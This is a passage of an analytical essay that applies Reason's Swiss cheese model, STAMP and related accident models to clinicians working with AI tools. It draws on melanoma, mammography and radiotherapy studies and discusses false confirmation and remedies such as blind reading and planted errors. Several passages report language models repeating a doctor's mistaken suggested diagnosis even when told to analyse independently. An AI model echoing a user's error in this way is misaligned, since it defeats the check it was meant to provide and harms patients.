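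Reason's model can account for this example, since a hole is a weakness and not necessarily a breakdown, and a badly chosen stand-in is a latent condition. But this explanation is useful mainly after the event. A developer who tests the program against its specification will find nothing wrong, and neither will a hospital that repeats the developer's tests. Kroll and colleagues conclude that good test results for a component are necessary but do not show that the whole system is safe. Anyone who uses Reason's model before an accident should therefore look for holes in what a machine was built to do, as well as in how well it does it.

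### Are the layers separate?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, has called the model a reinvention of a much older one. In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of five dominoes in which the first brings down the rest when it falls. The dominoes stood for a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident and the injury.

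Hopkins objects that the barriers in Reason's model do not fall like dominoes. When one fails, the next is still standing and will normally stop the hazard. Hopkins is right about what Reason meant, but he accepts in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the others to collapse. He adds that this "is not the fault of the model".

In some human-machine pairs, one error can cause the other. When a dentist tells a chatbot which diagnosis she suspects, and the chatbot repeats her mistaken diagnosis, her error has undermined the check that should have caught it. The model's drawing of slices doesn't prompt an investigator to ask whether the first error caused the second, but the study of jaw and mouth diagnoses suggests that this happens often enough, though not every time, to justify the question.

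Hollnagel put the objection in more general terms in 2004, when he sorted accident models into three groups. In simple linear models, one event leads to another. In complex linear models, latent conditions combine with unsafe acts, but the causes still run in one direction towards the accident. In systemic models, causes and effects influence each other. He placed Reason's model in the second group. Sidney Dekker, another critic, worried that such models may lead people to imagine a system as a set of independent parts, and so to improve each part but neglect the whole. For example, a hospital could train its doctors and buy a more accurate program but never test how the doctors perform with it.

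Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics have attacked only the 2000 drawing. A 1995 version used double-headed arrows to represent feedback and showed human error and the failure of defences as two distinct routes to an accident. They also call the model systemic, as Reason did, because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers. They argue that some of the criticism has commercial motives, since consultants sell rival methods. Reason had a consulting business too, and these commercial interests don't determine whether the criticism is correct.

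The 1995 version shows that Reason had thought about feedback. But he soon dropped that version, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of nobody who used it afterwards, so it is a weak defence of the drawing that hospitals display. The two sides also use "systemic" in different senses. The model covers the whole organisation, as Reason said, but its slices do not affect one another, as Hollnagel said.

### A loop between a doctor and her alerts

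In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) review research on medication safety. They consider the Swiss cheese model useful for understanding how layers prevent harm but object that it "does not represent iterative feedback or AI-specific risk".

The review contains a good example, although it isn't labelled as one. Clinicians override more than 90 per cent of warnings about drug interactions, mostly because so many are irrelevant. One proposed solution is a program that learns how each prescriber responds to warnings and suppresses those she is likely to dismiss. Suppose a doctor habitually dismisses a warning that she ought to heed, and the program learns to stop showing it. The next time she prescribes the two drugs together, she sees no warning and assumes the combination is safe. The hole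 in her layer has opened a matching hole in the program's layer, and the missing warning then helps her error persist.

Reason said that holes move, so his model does not rule this out. But a diagram drawn after the accident would show the same two aligned holes whether the program hid the warning or had no information about the interaction. Nobody has yet tested such programs in a randomised trial across several hospitals with harm to patients as the main outcome, so it is unclear how often they hide important warnings.

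Alruwaili and colleagues propose replacing the row of slices with a loop of five stages. Patient data go to an AI system, the system produces warnings, clinicians respond to them, the response affects the patient, and the hospital uses the results to correct the system. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this scheme, and they found the last stage to be the least developed in practice. The loop clearly describes the doctor and her alerts better than the slices do, but the correction depends on what information the system receives. Learning from patients' outcomes might restore the missing warning, but a program that learns only from the doctor's clicks will reproduce her mistake.

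### Do the holes line up by chance?

Kroll and colleagues dismiss the Swiss cheese model as an older model based on the assumption that failure is random. Perneger describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which supports that reading. Leveson also thought the model relied on the assumptions that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly at random.

Reason's theory leaves less to chance than his drawing does, because the holes that latent conditions open are not random. Hopkins goes further and denies that major accidents are extremely improbable. He argues that they happen because barriers that people believed were in place were not, and that a small number of organisational causes may lie behind all the gaps. On this reading, the objection applies to an analyst who multiplies small failure rates together as if the layers failed independently, and not to Reason.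 Still, the analyst would not see this mistake from the drawing, which has no way to show covariance between two layers.

Neither chance nor a common cause in the organisation fully explains why failures coincide. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, distinguish two ways in which an additional check can fail along with the first. If two physicists in an overworked clinic check the same radiotherapy plan and both overlook the same item because they are in a hurry, the failures have a common cause, the time pressure. If one physicist is in a hurry and the other misreads a confusing display, they overlook the same item for different reasons, which engineers call a common-mode failure without a common cause.

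A person and a machine can easily fail in this second way, as when an unusual mole misleads a doctor and a program for different reasons. An investigator who looked for one organisational cause behind both errors would find none and might attribute the coincidence to bad luck. But both errors would probably recur together on the next mole of that shape. The case itself connects them, and a case is neither a layer nor a latent condition in Reason's scheme.

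### How far back should an investigator go?

Reason wanted investigators to look beyond the person who made the error. By 1997 he worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards contributions distant in time and place from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze call this passage the first critique of his model. In 2004 Mark Young, Steven Shorrock and two colleagues put it more strongly, warning of "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where the main cause may have been ordinary human error.

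An investigator who looks for latent conditions will always find some. James Reason said so himself, and added that a deeper investigation would find more. Workplaces where nothing has gone wrong have them too. Finding that a ward was short-staffed on the night of an overdose is weak evidence that the shortage caused it, unless overdoses are more common on short-staffed nights, which investigators seldom check.

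Every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including the victim coming to work that day, so Hopkins advises investigators to concentrate on those that somebody can control. An investigator of the San Francisco overdose could trace it as far back as the 2009 US law that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records. The hospital can't change that law, but it can change the units on an order screen and reduce the number of pointless alerts.

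Investigators may be unable to trace a modern AI system's error back to its source. Reason's latent conditions mostly lay within one organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, whose managers could open its files. If a program has learned a common human error from its labels, the people who made those labels may have worked years earlier for a different company in another country. Kroll and colleagues point out that treating a large AI model as a single component hides the vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions inside it. A hospital's investigators may be able to say that the program was wrong but not why, which leaves one of the two questions for each layer unanswered.

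### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how well one could have foreseen an outcome once one knows it. Dekker uses it to argue against explaining accidents by looking backwards. He also argues that the past does not fully determine the future, so the causes of one accident will not predict the next.

Hopkins answers the second argument convincingly. Investigators look for changes that would have prevented the accident, and they can find these without being able to predict anything. He says hindsight bias is a danger when a court or a manager is deciding whom to blame, but hindsight helps when the purpose is prevention, because investigators can see what the people involved could not.

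Hindsight bias can distort an investigator's choice of remedy even if she blames nobody. An investigator who knows that the autothrottle had closed the throttles will find the falling airspeed at Schiphol obvious. She may then recommend that pilots watch their speed more carefully, and overestimate how many future crews will notice in time.

Hindsight is especially likely to distort judgments about false confirmation, in which a doctor and a program agree on a wrong answer. After the accident, their agreement looks suspicious, but at the time it looked like the far more numerous agreements that were correct. To learn whether a doctor should have doubted a particular match, an investigator would do better to mix that case with many ordinary ones, hide the outcomes, and see whether other doctors can pick it out.

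### What a control-based analysis would ask

Leveson proposed her own model in 2004, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which safety is treated as a problem of control. As Wong and Pawlicki explain it, a system has decision-makers (people, machines or organisations) at several levels. To keep the level below it safe, each decision-maker needs a suitable goal, the power to act, a reasonably accurate model of what it controls, and feedback about the current state. If one of these is missing, an accident can happen even though nothing has broken.

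The table applies both approaches to the infusion pump.

| Part of the system | Question from Reason's model | Question from STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Why did his check miss the wrong rate? | What did he believe the pump would do at a dangerous rate? |
| Pump | Why did the alarm stay silent? | Which rates did its settings treat as safe, and who could change them? |
| Link between the two | No separate question | Could the nurse tell from the silence whether the limit was still low enough to protect the patient? |
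| Management | Which earlier decisions opened the holes? | Did managers learn about the false alarms and the raised limit, and how did they respond? |

An investigator who used Reason's model well could ask every question in the right-hand column, and Hopkins considers Leveson's approach, STAMP, very similar to Reason's. The difference is that an investigator using STAMP must ask about the link, because the method requires drawing every control action and piece of feedback as an arrow.

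Wong and Pawlicki describe a real analysis of this kind. A woman with breast cancer was having her second session of radiotherapy. A monitoring system compared the surface of her body with a stored reference and would have switched off the beam if she had been too far out of position. But the software had loaded the wrong reference by default, the one for her "boost" (an extra dose to part of the breast). After treating her from one side, a therapist noticed that her position had changed. The difference was below the threshold for action, so the therapists checked the board she was lying on, found it set correctly, and treated her from the other side. One of them noticed the wrong reference only afterwards.

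The therapists believed the patient was in the right place, and the monitoring system appeared to confirm this because it was measuring from the wrong reference point. The analysis found that the planners had used different centre points for the main treatment and the boost, and that staff were unfamiliar with a software update that affected how to deactivate old references. Similar incidents had happened at other centres in the same group, but few people had discussed them, and the therapists had no clear guidance on what to do when a position looked odd. A search for latent conditions could have produced the same list. However, an investigator who drew the monitoring system as a slice with a hole might have stopped at "wrong reference loaded" without asking why the therapists found the reading convincing.

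According to Wong and Pawlicki, studies in health care have found that the STAMP method identifies more causes than root cause analysis, the technique hospitals commonly use. Users found STAMP's diagrams hard to understand and draw. Finding more causes does not necessarily lead to fewer accidents, and a method that few ward staff can use may lead to fewer improvements than a cruder one.

### Hot cheese

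*Hot cheese* keeps Reason's metaphor but treats the layers as active and changing, and more defences may cause more hazards. In the original Swiss cheese drawing, a slice only stops a hazard or lets it through. The hot cheese model better describes a pump with an alarm, since the alarm can make the nurse less careful and its false alarms can draw him away from another patient.

An extra layer of defence can do harm if people check less carefully because of it. Suppose a nurse working without an alarm misses 10 per cent of wrong rates. The hospital adds an alarm that misses 20 per cent and expects the two together to miss 2 per cent, assuming that they fail independently and that the nurse checks as carefully as before. If the nurse relies on the alarm and his own miss rate rises to 30 per cent, they miss 6 per cent, three times the expected figure but still better than no alarm. If his miss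 rate passes 50 per cent, patients would be safer without the alarm. Any hazards that the alarm itself creates would lower that threshold.

In Reason's drawing, adding a second slice leaves the first unchanged. The hot cheese model can show one layer affecting another, but it is no easier to refute than the original, since a layer that may help, do nothing or cause harm is compatible with any accident. It also can't be used to predict whether the nurse's miss rate will settle at 12 per cent or at 60. The hospital would have to measure that rate with and without the alarm.

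## When agreement should count as a check, and how to keep layers separate

A hospital that gives its doctors a diagnostic program must decide how to act on the program's answers. If doctor and program disagree, somebody must settle the question. If they agree, the hospital can treat the diagnosis as checked, or it can spend more time on the case even though nobody sees a problem. Medical ethicists have debated this choice since 2022, mostly without figures, but the melanoma counts allow a rough estimate of each policy's consequences.

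### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, wanted hospitals to use AI for second opinions as much as possible, because it is efficient and in some tasks accurate enough. They proposed a "rule of disagreement". If the program gives the same diagnosis as the physician in charge, she doesn't need to do anything more. If it contradicts her, she must ask another physician. Either way, she makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

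Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reconstructed the argument from three premises:

- Disagreement obliges the physician to justify her final decision, and agreement does not.
- Physicians who disagree can meet this obligation by discussing their evidence and reasons.
- A physician can't discuss reasons with an AI, because nobody can see how it reached its answer.

It would follow that a physician whom the AI contradicts needs a human colleague, and that a physician whom it supports does not.

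Jongsma and Sand rejected the claim that agreement carries no obligation. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has some doubt, and she has to account for that doubt even if her colleague agrees. Two doctors can also reach the same diagnosis by different rules of thumb, or by coincidence, and they won't find this out unless they compare their reasons. Jongsma and Sand largely accepted the other two premises, which weakens the rule further. If a physician can't compare reasons with an opaque program when it disagrees, she can't do so when it agrees either, so if the AI's disagreement calls for another physician, its agreement does too.

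Jongsma and Sand seem to be arguing that the rule defeats itself, although Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, read them as recommending a second human opinion in every case. Jongsma and Sand admitted that consulting a second physician every time would make diagnosis slower than it was before the AI, and thought this might be a good reason to drop the rule. They pointed instead to programs that doctors can interpret and to training doctors to notice when a program's accuracy declines or its data are poor.

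In the melanoma study, agreement with the AI was evidence that a physician's diagnosis was right. The physicians' unaided diagnoses were right 85 per cent of the time when the AI agreed and 29 per cent when it disagreed, so Kempt and Nagel had good grounds for treating the two situations differently. But a 15 per cent chance of error is a lot for a dangerous cancer. The philosophical argument can't establish how much checking a hospital should do when the two agree, because that depends on how much harm an error does and how many errors a review would correct.

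### What the rule would cost

The table applies three policies to the 1,508 diagnoses in the melanoma study, with each physician's unaided answer as the initial diagnosis.

| When a second physician reviews the case | Cases reviewed | Initial mistakes among them | Initial mistakes nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if physician and AI differ | 505 | 359 | 150 |
| If they differ, plus a random tenth of agreed cases | about 605 | about 374 | about 135 |
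| Always | 1,508 | 509 | 0 |

A hospital that followed the rule of disagreement would close 1,003 cases, and 150 of those would be wrong. That is 15 per cent of the closed cases and 29 per cent of all the initial mistakes. The rule is still a good way to choose cases for the second physicians, who would find 359 mistakes in 505 cases, while a random 505 would contain only about 170. Checking a random tenth of the agreed cases would add about 100 reviews, which would include about 15 more mistakes.

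These are not clinical error rates, because the researchers chose the lesions, no patient depended on the answers, and a clinic sees a far larger share of harmless moles. Better figures hardly exist. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* covers 11 prospective studies, only one of which reported how well dermatologists did with an AI's help. A web survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, had similar results to the melanoma study. On average, a dermatologist and the program agreed on 59 of 94 images, and about 7 of those 59 diagnoses were wrong. The rule would have closed those 7 cases, which made up roughly a fifth of the dermatologists' initial mistakes.

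Rosenbacke and colleagues estimated that false confirmations occur in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions. According to the version of the paper in Rosenbacke's thesis, they got this range by multiplying the physician's error rate by the AI's, which gives too low a figure when the same cases are hard for both. The top of the range, however, is too high. If a question has two possible answers and the physician and the AI both guess at random, they are both wrong 25 per cent of the time, so they would have to do worse than chance to reach 30 per cent. With more than two answers, they could both be wrong without agreeing. Rosenbacke and colleagues also conceded that the rule of disagreement seems good enough when the AI is more than 95 per cent accurate, since false confirmations would then stay below about 3 per cent.

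### What a second physician could change

A second reviewer can catch a mistake without correcting it. If a physician and an AI give the same wrong answer to a question with two possible answers, a second physician who disagrees is outvoted two to one. Her dissent matters only if it leads to something else, such as a discussion or a biopsy.

Suppose she is as accurate as the physicians in the study and has not seen the earlier answers. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the first physician's, both among cases the AI gets right and among cases it gets wrong. She would then disagree with about 327 of the 1,003 shared diagnoses and be right in only about 74 of those disputes. Even if the hospital accepted her answer in all 74, it would have to review nearly 14 shared diagnoses for each mistake it corrected, and it would also have to reject her answer in the other 253 disputes.

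The second physician would be more useful where the first physician and the AI disagree, because her vote would decide the diagnosis. On the same assumptions, about 330 of the 1,508 diagnoses would be wrong, including the 150 errors that nobody would review. The physicians who saw the AI's answers and decided for themselves got 413 wrong. Both estimates overstate the second physician's accuracy, because lesions that misled the first physician would often mislead her too.

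A hospital can set its policy with a simple comparison. Reviewing an agreed case is worthwhile if

P(wrong, given agreement) × P(the review corrects it) × harm of the mistake > cost of the review

The harm from a review includes any correct diagnoses it overturns and the distress and delay that a second opinion can cause. Rosenbacke's thesis similarly recommends adjusting the policy to the risk for the patient and the accuracy of the AI. If doctor and program agree on melanoma, a surgeon normally removes the spot and a pathologist examines it, so a false alarm leaves the patient with a scar. If they agree that a mole is harmless, the patient goes home without that examination, so the hospital should spend most of its reviews on these cases.

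### The case against a standard procedure

In a later paper, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue against any standard procedure for disagreements, whether it tells the doctor to defer to the AI, overrule it or call a colleague. They describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who can see that the patient is stable and afraid of another bleed, would rather wait and watch.

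Calling a colleague could take time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the colleague might suggest yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor may do better to let the program's advice partly change her mind and prescribe a short course. In their view, disagreement can be a useful sign that the evidence is uncertain, and she need not always resolve it by deciding who has more authority.

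The example is persuasive for treatments, which come in many forms and doses. A doctor who must say whether a mole is dangerous cannot compromise in the same way, although she can delay her answer and gather more evidence. The argument is less helpful when the doctor and the AI agree. Pozzi and colleagues accept that the two can agree for different reasons and both be wrong, and they cite the work on false confirmation. But without a procedure, the doctor must decide whether to look again, and in the experiments doctors rarely reopened a diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. A hospital that wants some of those cases checked probably needs a rule that does not depend on anyone feeling doubt.

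Current law has the same gap. Pozzi and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. That power helps a doctor only if she suspects an error, and she has little reason to suspect one when the system repeats her own mistake.

### Does the pair beat its better member?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat the people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and there were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The melanoma study fits this pattern, since the AI's help reduced the physicians'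 errors to 413, but the AI made only 296 by itself.

The meta-analysis covered work published up to the middle of 2023, so the models in it are out of date. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) helps explain its result. In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence appeared high. A person can therefore ignore good advice on one claim and fail to think about the next.

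Combining answers can still help. In the written diagnostic cases described earlier, a formula that pooled a physician's answer with a model's did better than either alone. The physician did not have to weigh the model's answer against her own. Most of the remedies that follow also keep the two answers separate for longer.

### Answering before seeing the machine

Rosenbacke and colleagues advise physicians to reach their own diagnosis before they consult the AI. This prevents copying and leaves a record of each physician's first answer. It also takes more time, since a physician can't use the AI to shorten her own examination.

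Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists in the MASAI breast-screening trial read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then again with any marks it had made. The trial had good results, but it tested a whole procedure, so those results don't show how much reading in this order contributed.

Having doctors answer before they see the program's answer does not protect them when both independently make the same mistake. In the web survey, dermatologists gave their own diagnoses first. They later changed about 1 per cent of their wrong diagnoses when the program's diagnosis was the same, and 46 per cent when the program's was correct. In the latter case, they still kept over half of their wrong diagnoses. Rosenbacke attributes some errors of this kind to commitment bias, the tendency to stand by a decision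 once made. Asking doctors to record a first answer may strengthen that tendency, especially if colleagues can see who changed their minds.

### Reading blind, with a third party to settle differences

Breast screening has long used two human readers. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to do this. Researchers have added AI in two quite different ways.

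*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI acted as a third reader. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Reading by all three was better than conventional reading. This design prevents radiologists from relying on the AI and ensures that examinations flagged only by the AI are discussed. However, it saves no reading time and adds cases to the meeting, where a cancer flagged only by the AI can still be dismissed.

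The MASAI procedure saves time by having one radiologist instead of two read most examinations. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the score was low and the single radiologist saw nothing wrong, the woman got the all-clear. This is close to the policy Kempt and Nagel proposed, in which agreement between one doctor and the machine is enough to decide the case. In MASAI, however, a second doctor was assigned when the score was high, before anyone knew whether the first would disagree with the machine.

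The test of such a policy is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman's screening was clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 with two radiologists. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This meets the trial's standard, which allowed a rate up to 20 per cent higher, but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent with two radiologists, and it cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

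The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a hospital can safely let a doctor and a machine close a case together, but it took place in a setting where agreement is nearly always right. About one woman in 650 had an interval cancer, whereas 15 per cent of the shared melanoma diagnoses were wrong. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the evidence comes from a single trial, in one country and with one AI system. The review found that the accuracy of such systems varied widely between studies, for reasons it could not identify, and it advises each screening programme to test a system locally. Because MASAI had no group in which AI read alone, its results can't show whether the doctor and AI together did better than the better of the two would have done alone.

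Better software may not be a better check on radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the same product on past screening examinations. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the older version. The newer version agreed more often with radiologists who were right, but was no more help with the cancers they had missed. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have expected an improvement for both groups of cancers.

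### Keeping the guess from the model

A language model given the doctor's suspected diagnosis tends to repeat it, as the study of jaw and mouth diagnoses showed. The obvious remedy is to withhold that diagnosis until the model has answered. Instructions to analyse the case independently were not enough in the trial with GPT-4.

The separation therefore has to be part of the software. For example, the program could send the patient's findings to the model in a new session and store the reply before the doctor enters her own diagnosis. She would then see both answers side by side. She could discuss her theory with the model afterwards, but the stored reply would remain the second opinion.

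This takes little computing time, but it withholds a clue that is often right. A hospital might accept that loss in a tool that checks a clinician's diagnosis, but not in one that helps the clinician write a treatment plan.

A doctor's guess can also affect how she describes the case, because her suspicion shapes the questions she asks. Conti and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who refers a woman with a lump, stresses her family history of breast cancer and calls the finding suspicious. The radiologist then recommends a biopsy for what looks like a benign nodule. A model given the referral letter could be influenced in the same way. A hospital could give the model only the images and test results, but that would leave out the family history, which is relevant. The evidence for this remedy also comes from test questions and written cases, so its effect on patients is unknown.

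### Re-examining a sample of agreements

A hospital has to check some agreed cases to know how often they are wrong, and it can estimate the rate from a random sample. In the melanoma study, a sample of 100 agreed cases would contain about 15 mistakes, giving an estimated error rate of between 9 and 23 per cent. A hospital that had expected 2 per cent would learn that something was wrong.

The sample is much less useful for correcting mistakes. If the reviewer is another physician of the same ability, she would object to about 33 of the 100 diagnoses and be right about 7 of them, by the same arithmetic as before. The hospital needs better evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history, than another look at the same picture. The reviewer should also not know that she is looking at agreed cases, because the earlier agreement may influence her too. Mixing them with disputed cases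 would keep her from knowing.

Random sampling works badly when errors are rare. If one agreement in 650 is wrong, a sample of 100 has an 86 per cent chance of containing no errors, which a manager might take as proof of safety. Screening programmes avoid this problem by starting from the interval cancers and reviewing the earlier images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 such cancers and judged that 8 had been plainly missed and another 10 had shown small but significant signs. A hospital could learn most from these 18 cases. The method is slow, though, because the cancers take months or years to appear, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software.

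### Planting known errors

Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener is told right afterwards that the picture was a test, and the service learns how many of these weapons its screeners find. A hospital could test its reviewers the same way by slipping cases with known errors into their ordinary work. This would also give reviewers practice at finding errors, since real ones are too rare to keep them alert.

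In the study of radiotherapy plans described earlier, a test that counted only detections would have given full marks to the physicists who caught every planted margin error, even though they also objected to many correct margins. The hospital therefore needs to test reviewers on sound cases as well as faulty ones, and to count both missed errors and false objections. It also needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent.

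False confirmation is harder to plant, because nobody knows in advance which cases a particular doctor will get wrong. The hospital could reuse old cases in which several doctors and the program made the same mistake and a biopsy later revealed it. If a doctor repeats the mistake and the program agrees, the hospital can see whether anything makes her look at the case again.

Planted errors take up working time, and staff may resent them as traps. A fake result must never reach a real patient's record, so the test software introduces a new hazard. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. If they come to expect an error in every twentieth case when the real rate is one in a thousand, they will probably raise more false alarms.

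### Consulting a second source of data

Separate answers are of little use if both rest on the same faulty input. Suppose a laboratory swaps a fraction *s* of its samples, and everyone who interprets a swapped sample reaches the wrong diagnosis. Then

P(all wrong) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × P(all wrong, given the right sample)

If the laboratory swaps one sample in a thousand, and two readers each err independently on 5 per cent of the rest, both are wrong in 0.35 per cent of cases. With a third reader of the same quality, all three are wrong in 0.11 per cent. Adding more readers, human or machine, can't bring the figure below 0.1 per cent, because they would all read the same swapped sample. Taking a second sample from the patient could reduce it further.

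The review of interval cancers shows a similar limit. In 19 of the 46 cases (41 per cent), the radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the screening images even though they knew it had appeared later. Some of these tumours may not have existed at the time, and another reader of the same images could hardly have found any of the 19. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and a wrong place in 11. To find the others, a screening service would need a different examination, such as ultrasound, or a shorter gap between rounds.

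Pozzi and colleagues list gathering further evidence and repeating tests among the sensible responses to a disagreement. These steps would be at least as valuable after some agreements, but agreement gives the doctor no reason to take them. Taking them for every patient would be expensive, and each additional test adds false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. A hospital could reserve them for cases of agreement in which a mistake would be serious and the patient's condition doesn't quite fit the diagnosis.

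The second source also has to be actually independent, and somebody has to use it. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm was not independent, and the officers neglected the Loran-C set. A written requirement to record the satellite and Loran-C positions every hour would have exposed the drift if the officers had read each position from its own display.

### Showing uncertainty

A program can display its confidence in each answer so that the doctor can save her effort for the doubtful cases. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that people do this, since they made less effort when the AI was confident. Whether that is good depends on whether the confidence is justified. If the program is right in 99 per cent of the cases it marks as certain, the reduced effort does little harm. But if it is also certain that a rare tumour is a mole, the doctor will look less carefully at a case she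 is likely to misjudge in the same way.

Confidence figures from language models were a poor guide in the study of jaw and mouth diagnoses. Even a well-tested figure describes only the program. A doctor who has already reached the same diagnosis needs to know how often she and the program are wrong together, and the program's confidence doesn't measure that.

A hospital could show her that number instead. Next to a matching diagnosis, the screen might show that doctors and the program had agreed on 1,003 similar lesions and had been wrong about 150 of them. To get this figure, the hospital would have to record the doctors' diagnoses before they saw the program's, and later establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of the cases where they agreed. It would also have to restart the count after every substantial change to the software.
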